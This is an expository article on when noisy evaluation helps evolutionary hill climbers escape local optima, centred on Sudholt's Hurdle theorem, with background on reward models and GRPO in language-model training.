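# Can noisy evaluation help an optimiser escape local optima? Results from evolutionary search and their bearing on reward-model noise

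## Hill climbing, reward-based training and the kinds of noise

Hill climbing is a search method that makes small changes to a current solution and keeps each change that does not lower its score. Some of the simplest hill climbers are evolutionary algorithms, a family of search methods loosely modelled on mutation and selection. Engineers use evolutionary algorithms for tasks such as designing water networks and planning mines. In practice the score often contains random errors, called noise, because a measurement fluctuates or because something alters the solution before it is scored.

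Noisy scores can make a hill climber wrongly judge which of two solutions is better. Mathematicians have proved that such errors help the search escape local optima in some cases and ruin it in others. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) gives the usual reason to expect harm, which is that noise misleads the search and so makes the best solutions harder to find. Errors can help because a hill climber that compares every pair of scores correctly gets stuck for ever once it reaches a solution that every small change would make worse, even if much better solutions exist elsewhere. A wrong comparison would let it move. Whether noise helps or harms is also a question for language models, because developers train them on scores that contain errors.

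### Landscapes and local optima

A fitness landscape consists of a set of candidate solutions, a function that assigns each candidate a score (its fitness), and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) gives this definition and notes that two strings of 0s and 1s are usually treated as neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. For example, the neighbours of 1011 are 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010.

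The simplest standard example is OneMax, whose fitness is the number of 1s in the string. On four bits, 1011 has fitness 3 and the best string, 1111, has fitness 4. Any string that contains a 0 has a better neighbour, so a hill climber can always improve until it reaches the string of all 1s.

That way up disappears if every four-bit string with exactly three 1s scores 1 and all other strings keep their OneMax score. The string 1100 now scores 2 and each of its four neighbours scores 1. This makes 1100 a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one (here 1111, with fitness 4) exists elsewhere. Whether a string is a local optimum depends on what counts as a small change. If flipping two bits at once were a single step, 1111 would be a neighbour of 1100, and 1100 would no longer be a local optimum.

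### Two hill climbers and the time they need

Most of the theory concerns two algorithms. One is randomised local search (RLS), which starts from a random string x of n bits. At each step, it copies x and flips one bit of the copy, chosen uniformly at random, to produce y. If f(y) ≥ f(x), where f is the fitness, then y replaces x; otherwise x stays. RLS repeats this step until stopped. Because ties go to the new string, RLS can move across a region of equal fitness, but it never accepts a string that it measures as less fit.

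The (1+1) EA, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one offspring, differs from RLS only in how it makes y. It flips each of the n bits independently with probability 1/n. On average it flips one bit, though it may flip none or several. On the altered landscape above, RLS can never leave 1100, but the (1+1) EA can if it flips both 0s and neither 1, which happens with probability (1/4)² × (3/4)², or about 1 in 28. The chance of flipping k particular bits and no others is below 1/nᵏ, so with 100 bits, the chance of flipping the four needed to escape is less than 1 in 100 million per attempt.

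The usual measure of performance is the expected optimisation time, which Doerr and Neumann (2020), in *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms*, define as the average number of solutions the algorithm constructs until it first produces an optimal one. It counts evaluations because scoring a candidate often uses more resources than any other step. When the score is noisy, the target is still a solution with the best true fitness. Droste (2004), in *Analysis of the (1+1) EA for a Noisy OneMax*, chose this convention because the string with the highest noisy score may be far from any true optimum.

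Runtime analysis is the branch of theory that proves how this time grows with n. For example, if RLS on OneMax has k zeros remaining, a random flip hits one of them with probability k/n, so the next improvement takes n/k attempts on average. Adding these waits for every k down to 1 gives a total that grows in proportion to n log n, written Θ(n log n). For 100 bits and a random start, this is about 450 evaluations. O(n log n) means only that the total grows no faster than a constant times n log n.

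The most important distinction in this literature is between polynomial and superpolynomial time. A time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵, and superpolynomial if it eventually outgrows every such power. Doerr (2020) explains in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* that theorists treat polynomial time as efficient and anything larger as inefficient. With n = 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The convention is coarse, since n⁵ is already too slow for many purposes.

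### Where an error enters, and whether it comes back

Prior noise alters a copy of the string before the evaluator scores it. In Droste's version, one-bit noise, the evaluator flips one random bit in the copy with probability p and returns the copy's score. Take 1011, whose true OneMax fitness is 3. If the noise flips the second bit, the evaluator scores 1111 and returns 4. If it flips the first bit, the evaluator scores 0011 and returns 2. The search receives only the score and keeps 1011. Droste had in mind applications where a complicated process turns the bit string into the object under test, and that process may fail even if the test is exact. Another common version, bitwise noise, flips each bit independently, so it can return the score of a string that differs in several bits.

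With posterior noise, the evaluator computes the correct fitness and then adds a random amount, so 1011 with a true fitness of 3 and a draw of −1.4 gets a score of 1.6. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) uses the standard choice, a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The difference between prior and posterior noise matters on uneven landscapes, because one-bit prior noise always returns the fitness of the string itself or of a neighbour. The landscape therefore limits the size of a one-bit prior error but has no effect on the size of a posterior error.

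Noise also differs in whether the error changes from one evaluation to the next. With fresh noise, the evaluator draws a new error each time. Three evaluations of 1011 under fresh posterior noise might return 3.4, 2.1 and 3.2, which average 2.9, and more readings would tend to bring the average closer to 3. With m independent readings, the typical error of the average shrinks by a factor of √m. Under prior noise, averaging removes the randomness but can leave a small offset. At p = 0.2, the average for 1011 approaches 2.9 instead of 3, because three of the four possible flips lower the score. The averages still rank OneMax strings in the right order.

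A fixed error is the same every time the evaluator scores a given solution. If 1011 has an error of +1.1, its score is 4.1 on the first evaluation and on the thousandth, so the average of its scores is also 4.1. A search with a fixed error is therefore a noise-free search on a different landscape. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2022) build such a landscape in *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* by drawing one error for every string in advance and adding it to the string's OneMax value. The literature calls this frozen noise, as Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) do in *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*.

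Under fresh noise, the designer of a hill climber must also decide whether to keep the parent's score or measure it again. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls these options single-evaluation and re-evaluation. Under single-evaluation, the algorithm scores each string once and keeps the number. If 1011 gets a 4 by luck, it remains the parent until some offspring scores 4 or more. Under re-evaluation, the algorithm scores the parent again at every comparison, so 1011 will probably get its true score of 3 at the next step. Re-evaluation takes two evaluations per step instead of one, and it exposes a correctly scored parent to new errors. If 1011 later scored 2, the worse string 1010, correctly scored at 2, could replace it.

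Most of the theory assumes re-evaluation. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, point out that this also requires the user to expect noise in advance, since nobody would score a string twice in a noise-free setting. If a string's error is fixed, re-evaluation makes no difference because it gives the same score.

### Training a language model on human preferences

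A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from probabilities set by its parameters. It therefore defines a probability distribution over complete outputs for any prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward, and it corresponds to fitness in evolutionary search.

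Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) obtains the reward from people's judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a model pretrained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then show annotators two outputs for the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. Comparing two answers is usually much easier than writing an ideal one.

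The developers fit a reward model to these preference labels, typically using a language model whose final layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent. This assumption allows for annotators who sometimes choose the worse output. The developers then find the reward model parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards.

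Annotators' mistakes are random, but a trained reward model normally gives the same prompt and output the same score every time, so any mistakes it has learned act as fixed errors.

The last stage changes the policy, usually by a policy gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the quantity that such methods maximise, the average reward of outputs sampled from the policy. The training program samples outputs, scores them and subtracts a baseline, often an estimate of the average reward for that prompt, to get each output's advantage. It then adjusts the parameters to raise the log-probability of each output in proportion to its advantage, or to lower it if the advantage is negative. With a baseline of 0.6, an output with reward 0.9 gets a weight of +0.3 and one with reward 0.2 gets −0.4. Because probabilities sum to one,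 a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the average update unchanged. A good baseline makes individual updates less erratic.

RLS keeps one current solution and uses only the order of two scores to decide whether to replace it. In a policy gradient method, each sampled output instead shifts the whole distribution a little, by an amount that depends on the size of the reward.

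RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The training objective becomes the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to stop the policy from moving too far and exploiting weaknesses of the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead updates the policy from the preference labels, without a separate reward model.

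### Automatic checkers and GRPO

For some tasks, a program can judge the output. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests for code, answer verifiers and theorem provers among the checkers in use. The reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the field moving towards it from learned preference rewards. The approach suits mathematics and programming better than tone or helpfulness, which no such checker can judge.

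A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second network, often about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an output's probability, and it can include the penalty for drift.

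Suppose a checker passes two outputs in a group of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which reports training with groups of 8 and of 16, replaces such groups. The effect of a reward in GRPO therefore depends on the rest of the group, and a pass counts for more when most outputs fail. One wrong verdict also changes the advantage of every other output in its group.

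### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score, and the true reward is how good the answer is for the people it should serve. A checking program is also a proxy. If it compares only the final number of a mathematical solution, it will pass a faulty argument that ends in the right number, and it will pass that same output every time.

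Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy plus an error that depends on the prompt and the output. Training raises the proxy, but whether the true reward also rises depends on the error at the outputs the policy comes to favour. Those outputs may be rare or absent in the reward model's training data. In the theory of noisy hill climbing, the true fitness is a known function, such as the number of 1s, so researchers can prove exactly when the search reaches its maximum. Developers of language models have no such function for most of what they want, so they must estimate the true reward separately, for example from new human judgements.

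## How a misjudged comparison frees a hill climber from a local optimum

The clearest proof that errors can free a stuck hill climber concerns randomised local search (RLS) on an artificial landscape with many local optima. With correct scores, RLS almost always gets stuck permanently. Sudholt (2018) proved in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* that RLS finds the best solution in polynomial time if a small share of the scores are wrong.

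### The Hurdle function

The landscape is called Hurdle. Prügel-Bennett (2004), in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, introduced it to compare hill climbers with genetic algorithms, which can also combine parts of two parent solutions. The fitness of a string x depends only on z, the number of 0s in it:

Hurdle(x) = −⌈z/w⌉ − (z mod w)/w

Here ⌈z/w⌉ is z/w rounded up to a whole number, and z mod w is the remainder after dividing z by w. The parameter w, the hurdle width, sets the distance between one peak and the next. The string of all 1s has fitness 0, and every other string has negative fitness. With 100 bits and w = 14, the values around the last peak before the optimum are:

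| Number of 0s (z) | ⌈z/14⌉ | z mod 14 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (peak) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 27 | 2 | 13 | −2.929 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | −2.143 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | −2.071 |
| 14 (peak) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | −1.929 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | −1.857 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.071 |
| 0 (optimum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turning a 0 into a 1 usually raises the fitness, most often by 1/14, or about 0.071. The exception is a string whose number of 0s is a multiple of 14. From 14 zeros, for example, removing a 0 lowers the fitness from −1 to −1.929, and adding one lowers it to −2.071, so every such string is a local optimum. Strings with 1 to 13 zeros form a valley between 14 zeros and the global optimum, because all of them are less fit than a string with 14. The first step into the valley lowers the fitness by 0.929, and every later step towards the global optimum raises it.

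Without noise, RLS rejects every neighbour of a peak and never leaves it. It could avoid all the peaks only by starting with fewer than 14 zeros. A random 100-bit string has about 50, and the chance of fewer than 14 is below 1 in 100 trillion, so restarting from new random strings doesn't help. Nguyen and Sudholt (2020), in *Memetic Algorithms Outperform Evolutionary Algorithms in Multimodal Optimisation*, proved that two similar local searches need exponential time even with restarts, provided w is at most a fixed fraction, less than half, of n.

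Without noise, the (1+1) EA can leave a peak only by jumping to a string with at least w fewer zeros, since no other string is better. From 14 zeros, the only better string is the optimum, so the algorithm must flip all 14 zeros and none of the 86 ones in a single step. Nguyen and Sudholt (2018), in *Memetic Algorithms Beat Evolutionary Algorithms on the Class of Hurdle Problems*, calculate that this jump takes nʷ(1 − 1/n)^(−n+w) steps on average, which is about 2.4 × 10²⁸ in the example.

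Earlier peaks take less time to escape because there are more 0s to choose from. At 28 zeros, flipping any one of about 40 million different sets of fourteen 0s would work. The last peak therefore accounts for most of the total time, which is Θ(nʷ) for any w from 2 to n/2. This is superpolynomial if w grows with n. Raising the probability of flipping each bit to w/n, the best rate for the last jump, still leaves a wait of about 4 × 10¹⁷ steps in the example.

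### How the escape works

Sudholt adds one-bit prior noise, which affects each evaluation with probability p. RLS re-evaluates the parent at every step, and the errors in the parent's and offspring's scores are independent.

Suppose the parent is at a peak with i zeros. To move towards the optimum, RLS must first flip one of the 0s, which happens with probability i/n. The offspring then has i − 1 zeros and lies in the valley, so correct scores would lead RLS to reject it. Two kinds of error can make RLS accept it:

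- The evaluator overrates the offspring. If the noise turns one of the offspring's n − i + 1 ones into a 0, the evaluator scores a string with i zeros and returns the fitness of the peak. This has probability p(n − i + 1)/n.
- The evaluator underrates the parent. If the noise turns one of the parent's i zeros into a 1, the evaluator scores a string with i − 1 zeros and returns the fitness of the valley. This has probability pi/n.

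Either error alone produces a tie, which RLS accepts. The probabilities of the two errors sum to p(1 + 1/n). Subtracting the small chance that both occur still leaves at least p at the noise rates Sudholt considers. The probability of escaping in any one step is therefore at least p·i/n.

The climber now has i − 1 zeros and needs no further error. If the next flip hits a 0, which has probability (i − 1)/n, the fitness rises by 1/w and RLS keeps the change. If it hits a 1, the climber returns to a peak with i zeros, and RLS keeps that change too because the peak is much better. Once the climber reaches i − 2 zeros, it is much less likely to return to the old peak, because a flip back to i − 1 zeros lowers the fitness and RLS will reject it unless another error occurs. From there the climber can usually follow the slope to the next peak.

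The depth of the valley does not matter here. One-bit prior noise returns the score of a neighbour, so a misread peak can get exactly the same score as the offspring in the valley.

RLS must re-evaluate its current string at each comparison to cross the valley. Suppose it instead stored each string's score and had recorded the correct −1 for a string with 14 zeros. It would then accept only offspring that score at least −1, so the recorded score could never fall. It could still accept a string with 13 zeros that was overrated at −1. But a string with 12 zeros scores at most −1.786 even with an error, because its best neighbour has 11 zeros. RLS would reject all such strings and never cross the valley.

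### The theorem and its proof

Sudholt's theorem covers RLS with one-bit prior noise at any rate p up to 1/(6n), on Hurdle with width w of at least 2 log n (the logarithm is to base 2). The expected optimisation time is

O(n²/(pw²) + n log n).

A rough calculation explains the first term. An escape from a peak with i zeros takes at most n/(p·i) steps on average, and a fraction (i − 1)/n of escapes lead onwards. Crossing the valley therefore takes about n²/(p·i(i − 1)) steps, or roughly n²/(p·i²). The peaks have w, 2w, 3w and so on zeros, so the total is roughly n²/(p·w²) multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The second term, n log n, is the time spent climbing between peaks, as on OneMax.

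Wider hurdles therefore make the problem easier for noisy RLS but much harder for the noise-free (1+1) EA, which has to cross the whole valley in one jump. Noisy RLS needs only one error and two flips in the right direction, and such flips are more likely if the last peak has more 0s. If w is at least of order n/√(log n) and p = 1/(6n), the whole bound is O(n log n), the same as for RLS on OneMax, which has no hurdles.

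Nguyen and Sudholt found the same reversal for a memetic algorithm that makes no errors. This algorithm mutates a string, runs a local search from the result until it reaches a local optimum, and only then compares that optimum's fitness with the parent's. It also needs to flip only two 0s to get past a peak. One version takes Θ(n³/w²) evaluations, the same order as the first term of Sudholt's bound at p = 1/(6n).

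The rough calculation ignores later errors, which can push the climber back up the valley or away from a peak on the wrong side. The proof deals with these through a potential function g(i), which estimates the time still needed from a string with i zeros, up to a constant factor. It starts from g(0) = 0, and each additional zero increases it:

- At a peak, g(i) = g(i − 1) + n/(ip). The added term is the average wait for an escape, according to the bound above.
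- Elsewhere, g(i) = g(i − 1) + n/i + aᵢ·n²/(i²p(1 − p)²), with aᵢ = 2^((i mod w) − w + 1).

The term n/i is the average wait for a flip that hits one of the i zeros. The last term accounts for the risk of falling back to the peak. The factor aᵢ is 1 immediately after an escape and halves with each further step towards the optimum, because a return becomes less likely.

Sudholt then shows that g falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average, wherever the climber is. At a peak, an escape has probability at least ip/n and lowers g by n/(ip), so escapes lower g by at least 1 per step on average. False steps away from the optimum cancel little more than a third of this when n is large. Immediately after an escape, a fall back to the peak is very likely, but the large last term makes up for it. Ignoring factors of 1 − p, moving on has probability i/n and lowers g by n/i + n²/(i²p), which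 contributes an average fall of 1 + n/(ip). Falling back raises g by n/((i + 1)p), which is slightly less than n/(ip), so g still falls by about 1 per step on average. On the rest of the slope, the average fall is at least 1/2 per step.

The additive drift theorem, a standard result, converts this into a bound on the expected time. If a quantity falls by at least c per step on average until it reaches zero, the expected number of steps is at most its starting value divided by c. The largest possible starting value is g(n), and adding up its terms gives the stated runtime bound.

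Both conditions limit the damage from false steps. When a single 0 remains, RLS has only a 1/n chance per step of finding the optimum. With p at most 1/(6n), the chance that either score is wrong is at most a third of that. The condition on w makes the slope behind each peak long enough that a false step hardly ever takes the climber back to the previous peak.

### An example with 100 bits

For n = 100, the theorem allows widths of 14 or more and noise rates up to p = 1/600. At these limits, a search that starts with 50 zeros climbs to the peak at 42 zeros and then has to cross three valleys.

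At the last peak, with 14 zeros, the climber's chance of escaping is at least (1/600) × (14/100) per step, so an escape takes about 4,300 steps on average. Only 13 per cent of escapes lead onwards, because 87 of the 100 possible flips return the climber to 14 zeros. Crossing the last valley therefore takes roughly 33,000 steps. The same calculation gives about 3,500 steps for the peak at 42 zeros and 7,900 for the peak at 28. The whole search takes about 44,000 steps, or 89,000 evaluations, whereas the noise-free (1+1) EA takes 2.4 × 10²⁸ steps at the last peak alone.

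These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the bound p·i/n leaves out a third useful error. If the noise turns one of the parent's 1s into a 0, the evaluator scores a string with 15 zeros and returns −2.071. The offspring's correct score of −1.929 is higher, so RLS accepts it. With this error included, escaping the last peak takes about 2,300 steps and crossing takes about 18,000.

### What happened in experiments

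Sudholt tested RLS and the (1+1) EA on the same landscape, with n = 100 and w = 14. The noise rate started at about one in a million and doubled with each setting up to 1/2. Each average came from 1,000 runs, and a run stopped after a million steps if it had not found the optimum.

RLS was very efficient at every tested noise rate from 1/1,024 to 1/16. The highest rate is almost 40 times the theorem's limit of 1/600, so the theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary in practice. At lower noise rates, the time grew roughly in proportion to 1/p, as the bound predicts. With an error rate of one in a million, the last valley alone would take tens of millions of steps, far more than the step limit. Bitwise noise gave almost the same results as one-bit noise.

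From p = 1/8 the average time rose sharply. A calculation for the last slope suggests why. With i zeros left, the probability of a step forward is about i/n, and that of a false step back is about p(n − i)/n. At p = 1/16 the two probabilities are equal at about 6 zeros, well clear of the peak at 14. At p = 1/8 they are equal at about 11 zeros, so the search tends to stay near the top of the valley, where a few false steps back return it to the peak.

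The (1+1) EA behaved much like RLS at w = 14, though over a narrower range of noise rates. At w = 6, which is below the theorem's minimum width, RLS still worked well at noise rates from 1/1,024 to 1/32. But the (1+1) EA failed in every run except one, which found the optimum after 519,377 steps at p = 1/128.

The (1+1) EA can undo an escape that noise made possible, because it can jump back to the peak from further down the valley. Suppose it has escaped from the peak at 6 zeros and reached 4 zeros. At each step, it has about a 17 per cent chance of flipping exactly two 1s and returning to the peak, and about a 1.5 per cent chance of flipping exactly one 0 and moving on. RLS cannot make this jump, though the same ability helps a search leave local optima when there is no noise. The danger passes sooner when the hurdles are wider. At w = 14, the (1+1) EA is about as likely to move on as to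 jump straight back once it is three steps from the peak.

### Does noise blur the landscape?

Sudholt's intuition is that noise smooths out the landscape, blurring the peaks so that the search can follow the slope beneath them. He links this to the "annealing of peaks" that Rana, Whitley and Cogswell described for search in continuous spaces in *Searching in the presence of noise* (1996). They also found that noise introduces false local optima.

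RLS escapes the local optimum on Hurdle because it acts on single readings, and an occasional reading is wrong by almost a whole unit. Blurring, in the sense of removing the peak from the average noisy score, does not explain the result. At p = 1/600, the average score is about −1.002 for a string with 14 zeros and −1.927 for one with 13, so the peak is almost as high above the valley as it is without noise. It would disappear from the averages only at a noise rate of about 1/2. If RLS averaged many readings before each comparison, it would hardly ever make the mistake that lets it escape. Evaluating several offspring per step also harms the search, because it too makes a false acceptance less likely.

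The kind of error also matters. One-bit prior noise is usually absent, but when it occurs it can be as large as the drop from the peak. Normally distributed posterior noise affects every score, so errors large enough to hide the drop of 0.929 also hide the steps of 0.071 on the slope. For RLS to accept a valley string about as often as in the example, the normal errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.24. RLS would then also accept about 42 per cent of offspring that are one step worse on the slope. On any slope with fewer than about 42 zeros, false steps would outnumber correct ones.

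Smaller normal errors do not solve the problem. With a standard deviation of about 0.02, false steps would be no more common than correct ones even when only one zero remained, but the chance of accepting a valley string would be about 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Sudholt's theorem therefore does not carry over to normal posterior noise on Hurdle, even though the landscape and the algorithm are the same.

Normally distributed noise can still help on landscapes where the drops are not much larger than the useful steps. Levitan and Kauffman (1995), in *Adaptive Walks with Noisy Fitness Measurements*, simulated hill climbing with this kind of measurement error on NK landscapes, which are random landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. Climbers did better with a small amount of noise than with none. With more noise, they "melted" off the peaks and wandered over larger regions.

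### The need for an underlying slope

Errors on Hurdle do not favour steps towards the optimum. At the peak with 14 zeros and p = 1/600, RLS falsely accepts a string with 15 zeros about once in 690 steps and one with 13 zeros about once in 2,300. False steps away from the optimum are more than three times as common as false steps towards it because the string has many more 1s than 0s to flip.

Errors can move the climber off the peak at 14 zeros in either direction, but only the move to 13 can lead to a new peak. From 15 zeros, fitness rises back towards 14, and about 99 times in 100 the climber returns to the peak before it gets any further away. From 13 it also usually returns, but 13 per cent of the time it moves on to 12, where the slope leads towards the optimum.

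Hurdle is a "big valley" landscape, a term for the arrangement of the local optima, not the dips between them. Such a landscape may have many local optima, but they are easy to escape, and the overall trend leads to the best solution. Researchers first proposed this structure for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and later reported it in other problems, such as factory scheduling. Sudholt suggests that noise can be useful on such landscapes.

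Real problems do not always have such a simple structure. Ochoa and Veerapen, in *Deconstructing the Big Valley Search Space Hypothesis* (2016), studied four travelling salesman problems of moderate size and found that the big valley broke up into several smaller ones. The best solution was sometimes in the largest valley and sometimes in a small one. Errors that free a climber from one local optimum at a time would then tend to lead it towards the best solution in its own valley. To reach a better valley, it would have to move against the overall trend for many steps, much as RLS would on Hurdle to get back from the peak at 14 zeros to the one at 28.

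## Which landscapes gain from noise, and why the best algorithm never does

Sudholt's theorem on Hurdle covers one algorithm on one kind of landscape. Qian, Yu and Zhou, in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, give a more general test for whether noise helps. It compares where the search is likely to go next when evaluation is noisy and when it is not.

### A test based on the remaining time

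Each solution has a remaining time, which is the average number of steps a noise-free search needs to reach the optimum from there. Suppose we sort all solutions by remaining time, with the optimum first, and choose a cut-off in the list. Noise passes the test if it makes the next step at least as likely to land before the cut-off as it would be without noise. This must hold for every cut-off and from every solution except the optimum. The theorem is that noise which passes the test never lengthens the expected time to reach the optimum, wherever the search starts.

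The proof measures distance from the optimum by the expected remaining time without noise. Without noise, this distance falls by exactly 1 per step on average, because each step uses up one step of the remaining time. Noise that passes the test shifts the next solution towards shorter remaining times, so the distance falls by at least 1 per step on average. By the additive drift theorem, which Sudholt also used, the expected time with noise is at most the starting distance, which is the expected time without noise.

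Noise can fail the test and still be very useful. On Hurdle with 100 bits and width 14, a noise-free RLS that starts with five 0s only has to climb the last slope, which takes about 230 steps. Errors can only slow it down there, so the noise fails the test. But from almost any random start, RLS never reaches the optimum without noise, and the same errors let it get there quickly.

### Trap and OneMax

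Trap is a landscape on which fitness leads away from the optimum. The string of all 1s has fitness 2n, and every other string's fitness is the negative of its number of 1s. A hill climber therefore tends to move towards the string of all 0s, which is the farthest from the optimum. The (1+1) EA needs Θ(nⁿ) steps on average to find the optimum, and no other function of n bits with a single best string takes it longer.

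Qian, Yu and Zhou prove that posterior noise cannot slow the search on Trap if it either adds to the fitness a random amount drawn uniformly from a range no wider than 2n or multiplies the fitness by a random positive factor. The proof covers the (1+1) EA and variants that produce several offspring per step, as long as the algorithm flips each bit with probability below 1/2.

The optimum is at least 2n fitter than any other string, so neither kind of noise can make another string score higher. The search accepts the optimum whenever it is produced, with or without noise. Without noise, every other move that changes the number of 0s adds 0s, and the search takes longer to reach the optimum from strings with more 0s. Noise can only prevent some of these harmful moves or allow moves that remove 0s.

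On a three-bit Trap, the noise-free (1+1) EA needs an average of 18.9 more steps from a string with one 0, 22.5 from a string with two and 27 from 000. After one step from 110, the average remaining time is 17.9, exactly 1 less. If noise made the search reject half of its moves to strings with more 0s, the average would be 17.0, a drop of 1.9 instead of 1.

On OneMax the same argument works in reverse. Strings with fewer 0s have shorter remaining search times, and a noise-free search accepts every offspring with fewer 0s and none with more. Noise can only make it miss good moves or accept bad ones. Qian, Yu and Zhou conclude that no kind of noise can speed up the search on OneMax.

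The Trap theorem does not quantify how much time noise saves. If the errors were so large that the search accepted every offspring, it would be a random walk. Doerr (2021), in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, reports that such a walk takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ steps on any function with a single optimum. For 100 bits this is about 2 × 10³⁰ steps, which is far fewer than the roughly 10²⁰⁰ the noise-free search takes but still infeasible.

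The theorem also doesn't cover one-bit prior noise, the kind that helped on Hurdle. With such noise, the optimum can be scored as if it contained a 0, which on Trap gives it one of the worst scores.

### Are harder problems less affected?

OneMax and Trap are the easiest and hardest cases for the (1+1) EA among functions with a single optimum. Qian, Yu and Zhou therefore suspected that noise does less harm on harder problems. They tested this on Jump, whose difficulty depends on a gap width k:

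- A string with at most n − k ones, or with n ones, scores k plus its number of 1s.
- Any other string scores n minus its number of 1s.

On Jump with n = 5 and k = 3, strings with two 1s score 5 and are local optima, while the optimum scores 8. Strings with three 1s score 2 and strings with four score 1, so they form a valley in which fitness rises towards the local optima. With k = 1 there is no valley and Jump ranks strings as OneMax does, while with k = n it ranks them as Trap does. The (1+1) EA takes Θ(nᵏ + n log n) steps on Jump.

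The experiments used five-bit strings and three kinds of noise. The researchers added a random amount between −2.5 and 2.5 to the score, multiplied it by a factor between 1 and 2, or applied one-bit noise with probability 1/2. They ran the (1+1) EA 1,000 times from every starting string and calculated the relative change in average time. Noise did less harm as k grew, and at large k it made little difference or helped. In similar runs on Trap with three to five bits, noise shortened the search from every starting string except the optimum.

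These experiments are weak evidence for a general rule. A five-bit landscape has only 32 strings, and even the hardest case takes only about 3,000 steps without noise. The relative measure also makes noise look less harmful on hard problems. A delay of ten steps adds about 80 per cent to a search that takes 12 steps but only 0.3 per cent to one that takes 3,125. The relative change would therefore approach zero at large k even if noise caused the same delay everywhere.

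The researchers also assumed that the search keeps the parent's score instead of re-evaluating it. The proof for Trap holds without this assumption, because the optimum wins any comparison even if the search re-evaluates both solutions. But the Jump results may well depend on it, since on Hurdle, RLS could cross a valley only if it re-evaluated its parent.

### The argument from an optimal algorithm

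Noise can speed up a particular search algorithm, but not the best possible one for a given problem, meaning the one that needs the fewest evaluations on average. If noisy scores made that algorithm faster, a second algorithm could receive correct scores, add the same kind of random errors itself and otherwise copy the first. It would then need fewer evaluations than the best algorithm, which is a contradiction. Sudholt gives this argument and credits it to Akimoto, Astete-Morales and Teytaud (2015), *Analysis of runtime of optimization algorithms for noisy functions over discrete codomains*.

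The algorithm can imitate most kinds of noise in this literature if it knows how the errors are distributed. It can even imitate an error that stays fixed for each string, by drawing one number per string and storing it. It could not imitate errors that depend on where the optimum is, such as a bonus for strings close to it. Such errors would give the search information that the correct scores may not contain, so the argument does not apply to them.

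The argument also implies that if noise helps an algorithm that is far from optimal, some algorithm with noise-free evaluation does at least as well. In the 100-bit Hurdle example, noisy RLS needs about 89,000 evaluations because it scores both strings at every step. An algorithm that simulates the noise can store the parent's correct score. It needs an extra evaluation only when a simulated error occurs, about once in 300 steps, so its total is about 44,000.

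Sudholt concludes that "noise can mitigate a poor choice of algorithm". RLS is elitist, so it rejects any solution that scores worse than its current best. Evaluation errors can make a worse solution score better, so RLS sometimes accepts it.

### Accepting worse solutions on purpose

The Metropolis algorithm is the best-known algorithm that deliberately accepts worse solutions. Like RLS, it flips one random bit and accepts the result if the fitness is at least as high. If the fitness is lower by δ, it accepts the result with probability e^(−δ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 0.5, it accepts a loss of 1 about 14 per cent of the time and a loss of 2 about 2 per cent of the time.

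Simulated annealing uses the same rule but lowers the temperature during the run, so the search can leave local optima easily at first and later behaves more and more like a hill climber. The user must choose the starting and final temperatures, the rate of cooling and the number of evaluations at each temperature (*Simulation optimization*, 2017). With ordinary evaluation noise, by contrast, the error rate stays the same unless the user changes how the scores are obtained.

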